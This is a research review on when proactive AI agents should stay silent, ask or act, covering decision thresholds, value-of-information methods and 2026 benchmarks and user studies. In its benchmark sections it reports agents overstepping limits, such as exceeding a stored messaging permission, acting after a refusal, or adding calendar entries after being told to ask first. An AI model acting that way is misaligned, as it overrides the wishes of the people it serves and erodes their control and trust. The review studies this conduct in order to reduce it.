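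Simple records of who unsubscribed can be misleading. Someone who unsubscribes on Tuesday receives nothing for the rest of the week, so in the records, people who received few notifications unsubscribed the most. Yan explains that Pinterest avoided this by assigning people weekly limits at random and comparing unsubscriptions with the limit instead of the number received. Pinterest then waited four weeks to measure how active people were after unsubscribing, while Twitter waited two months for a similar model.

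### What should carry over to an agent's proposals

Distrust is probably the effect that carries over best to agents' proposals. People cannot know whether a proposal is worth reading until they have read some of it, so they will learn from experience how often the agent is right and adjust their attention accordingly. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that an agent should show its evidence, such as the airline's email beside the offer to rebook, so that people can check a doubtful proposal instead of ignoring it. This will work less well when people are busy with many other tasks.

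Overload should occur with agents' proposals too, and may set in with fewer of them. A person can dismiss a notification about a friend's photo with a glance, but each proposal requires a decision. The clinic study is the closest parallel because its reminders also recommended an action. Clinicians who had overridden the first reminder about a patient overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. The repeats may have been as irrelevant as the original, but that too is a good reason for an agent not to repeat a declined proposal unless something has changed.

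Habituation is harder to predict. An agent's proposals differ in content, which should slow habituation, and the steady response to the genetic warning suggests that people keep reading alerts that contain new information. But if every proposal arrives with the same sound and two buttons, people may get used to the format and press a button before taking in the content.

The platforms' results need more careful interpretation because platforms measured success by visits, clicks and time spent, all of which a good agent might reduce by finishing a job without bringing the person back to the app. An agent's developer can still copy the platforms' method of assigning people different notification limits at random and checking months later who has muted the agent. Muting an agent can do more harm than muting a social network, since a person who mutes an agent over newsletters and receipts will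 also miss its message about a cancelled flight.

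## Deciding whether to stay silent, ask or act

An agent that finds something useful to do can stay silent, ask the person, or go ahead. The best choice depends on how likely the person is to want the action and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule for this choice. An's survey of the subject is still organised around a version of that rule, though he finds that recent work on AI agents has rediscovered the burden of interruptions only piecemeal.

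### LookOut

Horvitz put the rule into LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When someone opened an email, LookOut used the words in it to estimate the probability that the person would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It had been trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked whether the person wanted help if it was medium, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the person to correct if it was high. In one mode, it asked through an animated character that spoke and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the email named no particular day, LookOut showed the whole week instead of guessing.

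If the person ignored a question, LookOut's character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer when the person was more likely to want help. LookOut also waited for people to read an email before offering anything, and waited longer when the email was longer. People could start the service themselves by clicking an icon, which makes LookOut a mixed-initiative interface, meaning that either the person or the system can take the next step.

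### Deriving the two thresholds

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. This is the average of the option's value if the person wants the action and its value if they don't, weighted by the probability of each. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, then

expected utility = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

In an example with invented figures, an assistant notices two overlapping meetings next week and could move one of them. Moving it without asking saves the person 10 minutes if they want the change, but if they don't, they lose 40 minutes apologising and putting it back. Asking first takes 3 minutes, so it saves them a net 7 minutes if they want the change and loses them 3 if they don't.

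| Option | If wanted | If unwanted | Expected minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +7 | −3 | 10p − 3 |
| Act | +10 | −40 | 50p − 40 |

Asking is better than staying silent when 10p − 3 > 0, which means p > 0.30. Acting is better than asking when 50p − 40 > 10p − 3, which means p > 0.925. The assistant should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.30, ask when it is between 0.30 and 0.925, and act when it is above 0.925. Even at p = 0.90 it should ask, because asking saves 6 minutes on average and acting saves 5.

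The same calculation works for any two options if the bolder one does better when the person wants the action and worse when they don't. The bolder option is best when p is above

threshold = extra loss if unwanted / (extra loss if unwanted + extra gain if wanted)

Compared with asking, acting loses 37 more minutes if the person doesn't want the change and gains 3 more if they do, so acting is better only if the probability that they want it is above 37/40, or 0.925. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm to someone who is concentrating, which raises this threshold, while missed help does more harm to someone in a hurry, which lowers it.

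### When a more expensive question leads to action

If the person is concentrating and a question takes 5 more minutes of their time whatever they answer, the expected value of asking falls to 10p − 8. Asking then beats silence only when p is above 0.80. Acting beats asking when 50p − 40 is greater than 10p − 8, which is also when p is above 0.80, so asking is never the best option.

The assistant now stays silent when p is between 0.30 and 0.80, as its designer probably intended. But when p is between 0.80 and 0.925, it now moves the meeting instead of asking first. At p = 0.85, there is a 15% chance that the person doesn't want the change. Each minute added to the penalty for asking raises the lower threshold by 10 percentage points and lowers the upper one by 2.5, so adding even one minute turns some questions into actions.

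*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, states the result in general form. If the value of each option is linear in p, the agent should choose the option with the highest value at the current p, and it should never choose an option that isn't the highest at any p. Ruling out asking in this way is a particular worry with language models, which may already ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews tests in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

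The example assumes that acting does not interrupt the person. That may be true of an assistant that moves a meeting in the background, but when LookOut acted, it opened a calendar window in front of the person. If acting also took 5 more minutes from the concentrating person, the upper threshold would stay at 0.925, and the assistant would still ask between 0.80 and 0.925.

The example also assumes that the assistant estimates harm correctly. If moving the wrong meeting offends a client and is as bad as losing 90 minutes, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.80 and about 0.91, even if the person is concentrating. An assistant that still estimates the harm at 40 minutes will act at p = 0.85 and lose the person 5 minutes on average.

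Waiting can also prevent the shift from asking to acting. Tang and colleagues point out that the value of staying silent includes the option to speak later. At p = 0.90, moving the meeting now saves 5 minutes on average, and asking now saves only 1. Waiting until the person has finished concentrating and then asking saves 6 minutes, less whatever is lost through the delay. Delaying a decision about next week's meeting by an hour does almost no harm, but a decision about a seat that an airline is holding until noon may not be able to wait.

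### What a question is worth

Horvitz's rule needs a value for asking but leaves the designer to supply it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent calculate it. The value of information is how much better a decision the agent can expect to make once it has the answer. Dong and colleagues apply the idea to vague requests, such as "book a flight to London", but the steps are the same for a proposal:

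1. A language model gives a probability to each thing the person might want.
2. The agent finds the action with the highest expected utility given those probabilities.
3. For each question it could ask, the model predicts the possible answers and how likely they are, and the agent finds the best action after each answer.
4. The agent averages the values of those best actions and subtracts the value it found in step 2. The difference is the question's value of information.
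5. The agent subtracts the cost of asking. If any question is still worth more than nothing, it asks the best one and starts again. Otherwise it acts on what it has.

If no answer would change what the agent does, the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is.

These steps give the same thresholds as before for the overlapping meetings. If the person always answers correctly, the assistant moves the meeting only when they want it moved, which saves 10p minutes on average. Without an answer, it saves the larger of 0 and 50p − 40 minutes on average. The answer is therefore worth 5 minutes at p = 0.50, 8 minutes at 0.80 and 4 minutes at 0.90. A question that takes 3 minutes is worth asking when p is between 0.30 and 0.925. An answer is worth most at p = 0.80, where acting and staying silent would otherwise be equally good. The 5 extra minutes were enough to rule out asking because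 they brought the total to 8 minutes, the most an answer can be worth.

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In one game, the agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal or 10 for diagnosing a disease, and lost 0.05 points per question. It guessed an alpaca after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident. Another method, which asked questions until it was 90% confident, needed 17. In the medical version, that method stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the agent continued to a thirteenth and changed its answer. The agent asked more questions when a mistake mattered more, while the other method used the same confidence threshold in both versions.

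The method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the rivals separately for each one. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did worse than the best rival at the two highest penalties per question. With a penalty of 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. It seems to have overestimated how useful the answers would be, perhaps because the same model predicted the answers and judged their effects. This is a worrying weakness for agents that serve busy people, for whom each question is a greater burden.

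### Separating need from acceptance

A single probability that someone wants an action can hide two different things. People may need help but refuse it because they are busy, or accept a suggestion they could easily have done without. PRISM, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, estimates the two separately. As Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe it, the agent chooses only between speaking and silence. If it speaks and the person refuses, it pays the cost of a false alarm, C(FA). If it stays silent when the person would have accepted, it pays the cost of missed help, C(FN), multiplied by the probability that they needed help. The expected costs are

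speaking: (1 − p(accept)) × C(FA)

silence: p(accept) × p(need) × C(FN)

The agent speaks if speaking costs no more than silence, which is when

p(accept) ≥ C(FA) / (C(FA) + p(need) × C(FN))

Suppose failing to give needed help is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the person has a 90% chance of needing help, the agent should speak when they are at least 36% likely to accept it. If the chance of need is only 20%, the threshold rises to 71%.

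PRISM first makes both estimates quickly. If the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, it runs a slower round of reasoning before deciding, which happens in about 11% of cases. In tests on records of coding, writing and daily life, 21% of its proposals were unwanted, compared with 29% when it never used slow reasoning and 25% when it always did.

Reasoning slowly only when it might change the decision makes sense, and it saved time. But the improvement over always reasoning slowly may be due to chance. The test set had only 233 clips, and when Fu and colleagues tried margins of 0.05 and 0.15 instead of 0.1, between 25% and 26% of proposals were unwanted.

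The evidence for keeping two estimates is stronger. When PRISM used only the acceptance estimate, 62.5% of its proposals were unwanted, compared with 23% when it used both. Fu and colleagues explain that people often accept helpful suggestions that come at a bad time. However, the formula adds no penalty for an accepted proposal, even though the person had to stop work to read it.

An appendix also gives a second, mistaken version of the threshold, with p(need) × C(FN) in the numerator. With that version, the agent becomes more reluctant to speak as the need for help grows. Fu and colleagues used this version to calculate their overall measure of benefit against burden, so that measure is poor evidence for the rule.

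### Small models that wake a large one

Estimating these probabilities with a large language model takes a lot of computation if the agent does it all day. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a desktop assistant that by default checked its user's activity every 15 seconds, using a language model each time even if the assistant then said nothing.

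Liu and colleagues use a much smaller model to detect when help might be useful. It keeps a graph, or network, that links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved, so repeated edits to one script are connected. It uses this graph to score how likely the latest event is to call for help. If the score is at least 0.5, it calls a language model and passes on the most relevant items. Each check takes about 11 milliseconds on a server, compared with 40 or more for the language models that Liu and colleagues tried in the same role.

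Suggestions improved with all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 points on a 100-point score that penalises both missed help and false alarms. Choosing when to speak accounted for a small part of the gain. When the language model ran on every event but still received the selected items, the average score was only 3.2 points lower.

The small model ranks events fairly well. Given one event that calls for help and one that doesn't, it scores the first higher about 74% of the time. But its scores are poor estimates of probability, with an average error of about 33 percentage points, so a designer shouldn't use them as p in Horvitz's rule. The model is better suited to being a first filter with a low threshold. A false alarm uses computing time but no human attention, because the language model can still stay silent. A miss does more harm, because the event never reaches the language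 model.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Horvitz's rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that people want the action in about 90% of the cases where the agent estimates 90%. With poorly calibrated probabilities, an elaborate rule can do worse than a simple one. Fu and colleagues tried the PRISM threshold, which varies with need, on a model they had not trained or adjusted for this. It missed 28% of the chances to help, compared with 8% for a fixed threshold of 0.5, and 32% of its proposals were unwanted, compared with 28%.

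Small errors in the estimated probability do little harm because two options are worth almost the same near the threshold between them. If the assistant with the overlapping meetings acts at a true probability of 0.90, when it should ask, the person saves 1 minute less on average than if it had asked. Serious overconfidence does more harm. If the assistant estimates 0.95 and the true probability is 0.75, it moves the meeting and the person loses 2.5 minutes on average, whereas asking would have saved 4.5.

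Developers can compare an agent's past estimates with what people wanted and correct for the difference. A simple correction cut the average error in PRISM's estimates of need from 22 to 12 percentage points, and in its estimates of acceptance from 13 to 7, but the share of unwanted proposals fell by only one or two percentage points. Agents also get less feedback to correct from when they stay silent, because they can observe a refusal but usually can't find out whether someone they didn't approach needed help. Tang and colleagues warn that learning only from visible acceptances can therefore leave out people who would have benefited. An agent can look for these missed cases by occasionally making a harmless proposal below its threshold, but each one uses some of the person's attention.

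### Who sets the price of a mistake

Nobody can say exactly how much time an unwanted change to a meeting wastes. Hui, Gustafson and colleagues complain in *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces* that most intelligent assistants don't account for many of the factors that matter when people use computers, even when the assistants use decision theory to handle uncertainty.

The rule doesn't need exact values, because the thresholds depend only on ratios. If the harm of an unwanted action is four times the benefit of a wanted one, an agent choosing between acting and silence should act when the probability that the action is wanted exceeds 0.80, whether the figures are 40 and 10 minutes or 4 and 1. LookOut let people set the values of the outcomes or choose the two thresholds directly. Choosing a threshold implies a ratio, so someone who wants an agent to be 95% sure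 before it acts is treating the harm as 19 times the benefit. Designers can also ask people to name a price, a method used by Horvitz and Apacible and in *Bayesphone*, a system for handling phone calls.

The harm from an agent signing a contract that nobody agreed to is much harder to quantify. Tang and colleagues argue that permission should be a limit on what the agent can do, and that no benefit should be large enough to override it. In their scheme, the agent first rules out every action that the person has not authorised and every action with too high a chance of severe harm. It then picks the best of what remains. Authorisation must come from a record of what the person agreed to, and the agent may not infer it from their behaviour.

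Limiting what an assistant has permission to do is the best way to keep it from acting instead of asking. If it has no permission to move meetings, a higher penalty for asking can make it ask less but can't make it move one. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes Electric Elves, a team of assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group in California. The group used it for more than six months and could set similar limits by forbidding particular actions. The drawback is that an agent without permission for a harmless action must ask, and if the penalty for asking is too high, it will do nothing even when the person would have welcomed the help.

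### Needs the person has not noticed

Suppose someone has booked a trip for March and their passport expires in February. If they haven't noticed, nothing they do will suggest that they want to renew it. LookOut learned what people wanted by tracking when they opened their calendars, and an agent that learned about passports the same way would assign a low probability to this need.

The rule can handle this case if p is the probability that the person would want the action once they knew the facts. An agent that has read the booking and the passport details can then give renewal a high probability, and asking about it also tells the person about the problem. Tang and colleagues allow for such cases by counting immediate benefits separately from long-term ones that the person would endorse.

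*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2025) raises a harder problem, which is that an agent can be uncertain only about possibilities it represents. An agent planning a trip can have well-calibrated probabilities for flights, hotels and passports and still miss what matters most if it has never considered that the trip might require a visa. Calculating the value of information does not help, because the calculation covers only the possibilities the agent has already listed.

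Changing the threshold can't solve this. The agent needs a separate way to look for what it has left out, such as checking the trip against a list of common travel problems. It would still need a rule for choosing which results to mention. Kaur and colleagues themselves warn that raising too many things people haven't thought of can overwhelm or misdirect them.

### Weighing messages one at a time

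An assistant following the simplest form of Horvitz's rule decides separately whether to send each message. Suppose it has thirty questions like the one about the meetings, each with p = 0.35. Asking each one saves the user half a minute on average, so the assistant sends all thirty, for an expected gain of 15 minutes. But if sending so many makes the user lose just one more minute per question, through fatigue or lost concentration, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of 15 minutes.

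Tang and colleagues' answer is to plan for the whole series of decisions, with a limit on total interruption. The limit adds a penalty to each message that reflects the value of the attention other messages could have used, so the agent can decide about one message at a time and still take the others into account. The penalty also discourages questions, so the agent needs firm limits on what it may do without permission. There is some evidence that assistants built on decision theory can help over a whole task. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, they substantially reduced people's work in two game-like environments, where mistakes presumably mattered less than in someone's calendar.

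Even a well-chosen penalty for asking cannot always put questions in the best order. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), several agents share one person, who can answer one question at a time. Each agent is missing a piece of information that it can look for in records or ask the person about. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task alone always picks the right question to answer first.

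In their example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the information itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first, at a total cost of 6.10 units compared with 6.14 for starting with B. Adding task C, which is the least urgent but which only the person can resolve, reverses the order. The person should now answer B first, at a cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A, because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, leaving them free for C.

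Wang and colleagues also show that asking more can be the better policy. An agent that has other work to do can send its question early, keep working, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given one more piece of useful work, even though the agent is choosing the best course overall. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

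For larger groups of tasks, one method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other and adds up the delays. In simulations with three or four tasks, its average loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The method assumes that the agents know their chances of finding each answer and that the person always answers correctly, though people who are tired of questions may not.

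## How well current AI agents judge when to speak

The decision rules in the previous section assume that an agent can estimate what a person wants at a given moment. In 2026 several research groups tested how well AI models do this, and most found that the models speak too early or do too much. Studies with real users are fewer and smaller, but they suggest that people tolerate many unneeded suggestions if they can easily ignore them.

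### Four errors and one misleading score

In the invented example, the assistant sends a needless message if it offers to file a receipt the person will never look at again. It misses a need if it says nothing about the cancelled flight. It sends the right message at the wrong time if it reports the held seat at 12:05, five minutes after the airline released it. It persists after a refusal if it suggests at 15:00 unsubscribing from a newsletter the person chose to keep at 10:00.

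A single accuracy figure hides these errors. Suppose the assistant checks for something to propose every six minutes between 8:00 and 18:00, or 100 times. Ten of the thirty possible proposals are worth sending, so if each comes up at a different check, silence is right at the other 90. An assistant that never speaks is therefore 90% accurate. Another assistant sends eight of the ten good proposals, including both urgent ones, along with 12 needless messages. It is right at 86 checks (8 good proposals and 78 correct silences), so its accuracy is lower, although most people would prefer it.

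Researchers therefore often report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of messages sent that were worth sending, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of worthwhile messages that the agent sent, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This assistant's F1 score is about 53%. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Proactive Agent* (2024), an early attempt to train models to propose tasks from records of people's activity, reached 66.47%. But F1 gives the flight and a colleague's birthday the same weight, and it doesn't measure persistence.

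How often an agent should stay silent depends on how much help the person needs. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of human instructors who watched someone do a physical task over video and talked them through it. When people had read the recipe beforehand, instructors said nothing after 69.6% of completed steps and made a necessary comment after only 12.9%. When people relied on the instructor for each step, instructors made a necessary comment after 65.9% of steps. The remaining comments were optional, such as "Nice", and a fair test should not penalise an agent for making them or for leaving them out.

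### Too early in group chats

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, separated timing from content by giving models a finished message and asking only when to send it. For their benchmark, PITCH, 89 people chatted by text in groups of two to four, either about a research topic or to plan a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as prices or train times. Members of each group then marked the best point for a message and the stretch where it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear. Everyone in the group agreed on at least one acceptable point for 77% of messages, but on the best point for only 30%.

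The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the most realistic version of the test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and could not take a message back. In easier versions, it could see five turns ahead or read the whole conversation first. People who had not taken part in the conversations also did the turn-by-turn version.

| Who placed the message | At someone's best point | Within someone's acceptable stretch |
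|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing everything | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Nearly all the live errors were early. Models sent 46.4% of messages before anyone in the group would have accepted them, and only 1.0% when it was too late for everyone. The outside people were early 39.7% of the time.

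This is weak evidence that people judge timing better than AI. The gap is small, and the paper gives the number of human placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning on, did better than the outside people: 32.8% of its placements matched a point that a group member had chosen as best. The group members whose choices served as the standard had also seen how the conversation ended, and it seems that anyone would struggle to guess where a conversation is going.

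The models' written reasoning suggests that they also frame the decision wrongly, comparing speaking now with never speaking and rarely considering speaking later. Wang and colleagues used another model to classify 4,349 records of this reasoning. The only argument for speaking was that the message was relevant in 92.8% of them, and the model considered waiting for a better moment in only 0.14%.

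Models speak too early partly because they decide whether to speak at every turn. If a model has a 3% chance of wrongly speaking at each turn, and the best moment is turn 25, it will speak too early 52% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁴). An assistant that checks someone's mail all day has the same problem, so the more often it checks, the higher its threshold for speaking should be.

PITCH counts every point within an acceptable stretch as equally good. Zhao and colleagues instead use a score that is highest when there is just enough evidence that the person needs help. For help that nobody has requested, it is

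before that moment: 1 − 0.7 × (time too early / time from first sign to enough evidence)²

after it: √cos(90° × delay / longest useful delay)

Suppose a pan starts to steam, it is clear 10 seconds later that it will boil over, and a warning is useless after 30 seconds. A warning scores 1 at 10 seconds, 0.83 at 5 seconds, 0.84 at 20 seconds, and 0.40 at 28 seconds. Three researchers rated six possible moments for each of 79 remarks. Even a simpler, linear version of the score correlated better with their ratings (0.83) than checking only whether the remark fell in the window (0.65).

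### Doing more than the moment calls for

An agent with access to someone's accounts must also decide how much to do unasked. Pei and colleagues tested this in HALO-Arena, a set of simulated apps belonging to 50 invented people. Each of its 400 scenarios contains a problem or an opportunity, such as a missing item for a trip. The agent sees events up to a certain point and can search mail, files and databases. It then takes one action or none. Twenty annotators judged 800 responses from each of ten models, and accepted silence when it was the right choice.

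The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 72.88% of its responses accepted, and the best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 56.63% accepted. Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 61.20% came too early or went too far.

Restraint has a large effect on how often annotators accept an agent's decisions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than its Gemini 3.8 Flash at 623 moments where annotators judged both. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.94 percentage points higher on accepted actions but 20.71 points lower on accepted silences. Qwen3.8-27B stayed silent in only 0.38% of its responses and never missed a need by staying silent. It would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only missed needs, but annotators rejected almost half of what it did.

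Annotators rejected some responses even though the agent had timed them well. Among these, 53% of reminders gave too little help and 76% of completed actions went too far. In one scenario, a stored permission allowed the agent to send a message with only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, so the annotator rejected its message as excessive.

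Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, found a similar pattern on simulated Android phones. In their 64 proactive tasks, the agent gets the current situation and a log of the owner's habits, but no instructions. If the owner has just arrived at work, for example, the agent might order coffee, ask first, or do nothing. GPT-4o simulates the owner and accepts or refuses what the agent suggests.

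No model did well on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 70.8% of the cases that called for action, the highest rate. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was better at staying silent, at 73.7%, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases where it should have. It stopped after 75.0% of refusals.

The researchers classified 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures as interventions it should not have made, 20% as missed chances to help, 15% as mistakes in operating the phone, and 5% as actions after a refusal. Its success rates imply only 20 failures, so the 5% is a single case. That figure also doesn't show that persistence is rare, because an agent can persist only if it has asked and the owner has said no.

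### A simulated week

These tests judge each moment separately, so they cannot measure how one mistake affects the next day. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to follow an agent for longer. It has ten scenarios of seven to ten simulated days, each with three versions of the user that differ in how much they let the agent do alone. The simulated user's reactions to the agent can change what happens later. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and three kinds of agent software, which supplies a model's tools, memory and permissions.

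Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work. But it correctly put urgent work first and deferred the rest only 51.7% of the time, and went exactly as far as the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. Every other model scored below 20% on deferring work. Switching the software that ran Claude Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its score for deferring work by about 21 points but slightly lowered its match with the user's wishes. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, which may have lowered some scores.

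Two other AI models graded how much the user would trust the agent. Their grades followed the quality of the work fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.70, and changed little when the agent overstepped. The 30 people whom Oh and colleagues asked to read week-long logs reacted differently. In one log, a user tells an agent always to ask before adding study sessions to the calendar, and the agent later adds one without asking, at a free time and with the right content. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting such wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them.

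The readers also cared about when the agent worked. Only 26.7% would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing, while 97.8% would accept work done overnight that needed correcting in the morning. The situations were hypothetical, and people may be less patient with real mistakes.

### What changed for real users

In two controlled studies, help that arrived unasked did not make people faster or more successful than help they had to request. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 programmers completed tasks with three versions of an assistant. One answered only when asked, and the other two also offered help unasked. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average, and completion time did not differ significantly between versions.

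Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles. A third had no help, a third could press a button for it, and a third got it automatically after a period of inactivity they had chosen. Time and help both cost money. All three groups made similar progress, and people without help kept more of their money than those who got it automatically.

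People still saw advantages in unrequested help. Programmers took about 19 seconds to take in each contribution from the proactive assistants, compared with 34.5 seconds when they had to ask, perhaps because the help fitted what they were doing. In the puzzle study, people with the timer rated the help 5.0 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.1 for people with the button. That difference became statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people used help or how far they got, both of which the timer could have affected. The "AI" was a search program that could always find the shortest solution, so its advice was equally good in both groups. The result is better evidence for letting people set a rule for when help appears than for letting an agent choose the moment.

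Despite their advantages, the programmers found the proactive versions more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the assistant that waited for requests, 4.61 for the basic proactive version, and 3.78 for a proactive version that showed where the AI was working and kept its conversations separate. The difference between the two proactive versions may be due to chance.

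Frequent suggestions can be tolerable when each one demands less attention. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Cornell University, 2026) describes a week-long study in which 16 people used an editor with AI "partners" that commented as they wrote. The writers chose each partner's role and when it should comment. Each comment first appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it.

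The writers ignored 58.27% of the 1,100 tags. Tags appeared about once a minute over 66 sessions averaging 17 minutes, twice as often as the supervisor's questions that raised stress in the 2008 email experiment. Yet the writers rated the help at 8.11 out of 10 and its timing at 7.85. They could ignore a tag by continuing to type, while people in the email experiment had to answer at once. The study had no comparison group, and all 16 writers already used AI regularly. Zhang and colleagues intended it to explore designs, not to measure whether the partners improved writing.

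Pauses were a poor signal in both writing and programming. Writers ignored 64.39% of tags that appeared after they stopped typing, but only 35.17% of those that appeared after they selected some text. Inactive programmers were often thinking hard and wanted to try for themselves before getting help. Programmers responded well to help after running a program or changing several lines at once, when they had something to check. Selecting code was a weaker signal than selecting prose, because some programmers select code just to keep their place.

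Unrequested help also affected people's sense of control. Programmers' awareness of what the AI was doing fell from 6.56 out of 7 with the assistant that waited to 4.17 with the basic proactive one. Half of them came to rely on the AI to write the code while they watched and reviewed, and one noticed paying less attention to what it wrote. The writers kept more control, partly because the partners phrased suggestions as questions and changed the text only when told to. Several still worried they would press the "Help Me Write" button too often if it was always there.

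Few studies last long enough to show whether people keep using a proactive assistant. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), programmers used one called ProAIDE in their own work for five days. The number of machines it was active on fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day. Eight of the 18 participants chose to continue afterwards, which the researchers take as a sign of lasting value, but ten did not. Timing also mattered. Programmers dismissed 62% of the offers of further help that came just after they had rejected an AI edit, and engaged with 31%.

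### What a test score can predict

Simulated users are good for comparing agents under identical conditions and for finding clear violations, such as a payment made after a refusal. A program can check the record for those. Model graders can help with less clear-cut questions. On 26 task records, Chen and colleagues found that combining a model's judgement with fixed rules came closer to four human experts' ratings than the rules alone. But the designer of a simulated user has to build in most of what matters about annoyance. If the designer assumes that people forgive a needless message after a day, an agent that sends one every day will do well.

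Tests also contain more occasions for help than ordinary life does. Qwen3.8-27B intervened almost every time in HALO-Arena, and annotators accepted 55% of its responses, so some intervention must have been right at more than half of those points. This matters for the assistant with 100 daily checks, which sends 80% of worthwhile messages and speaks needlessly at 12 of every 90 checks where it should stay silent. In a test where half the checks call for a message, 86% of the messages it sends are worthwhile. That share falls to 40% on the invented working day, and to about 11% on a quiet day with only two things worth mentioning, when it sends roughly 13 needless messages and one or two good ones. Its judgement is the same in all three cases, but its owner is much more likely to turn it off on the quiet day.

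The harm from needless messages also depends on how they arrive and how many came before. HALO-Arena resets after every response, so the tenth needless message in a day lowers an agent's score by no more than the first. Tests can also overstate harm. The writers' tags show that a test counting every ignored suggestion as an error would have failed an assistant its users liked. People also differ in how much initiative they want, so an average over 20 annotators of similar backgrounds is weak evidence of what any one owner wants. A long trial with real users, like Facebook's experiment with filtered notifications, is a better guide to whether people will keep an agent.

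## Caps and penalties on how often an agent speaks

Models that speak too early and too often need a limit that does not depend entirely on their own judgement. The simplest is a cap, a fixed maximum number of messages per period or task. The main alternative is a frequency penalty, where the agent sends a message only if it expects the message's value to exceed the penalty.

### Five messages a day or 11 minutes a message

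In the invented example of 30 proposals, suppose the assistant knows how many minutes each one would save the person, after subtracting reading time. The cancelled flight is worth 70 minutes and the contract 50. The eight moderately useful proposals are worth 16, 14, 12, 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5, and the 20 minor ones are worth 1 each. With a cap of five, the assistant should send the proposals worth 70, 50, 16, 14 and 12. With no cap and a penalty of 11 minutes per message, it would send the same five. Any penalty between 10 and 12 minutes gives the same result, because the sixth-best proposal is worth 10 and the fifth-best is worth 12.

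On other days the two rules differ, because a cap limits how many messages the agent can send, while a penalty sets how useful each message must be. If only minor proposals turn up, a penalty of 11 minutes per message stops them all, but a cap of five lets five through. If twelve proposals turn up that are each worth half an hour, the penalty lets all twelve through and the cap stops seven.

A penalty also requires more accurate estimates of each proposal's value than a cap does. If the assistant estimates every proposal at twice its true value, it still sends the same five under a cap, because their order hasn't changed, but under a penalty of 11 minutes it sends nine. Since many current models intervene too readily, a cap is the safer choice for them, and their owners can check it by counting messages. Using both may be better still, because the penalty keeps out trivial messages on quiet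 days and the cap limits the damage when the agent overestimates the value of its proposals.

### Deciding before the day is over

An assistant has to decide whether to send each proposal before later ones arrive. If it has a cap of five messages and sends every proposal, and proposals come every 20 minutes from 8:00, it reaches the cap at 9:20 and cannot report a flight cancellation that comes in at 11:10.

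The assistant should therefore compare each proposal with what it could do with the same message later. Let V(m, n) be the total value it can expect from m remaining messages when n more proposals are still to come. If it has m messages left, it should send the current proposal only if its value is at least

threshold = V(m, n) − V(m − 1, n)

which is what the assistant gives up by having one message fewer for the rest of the day.

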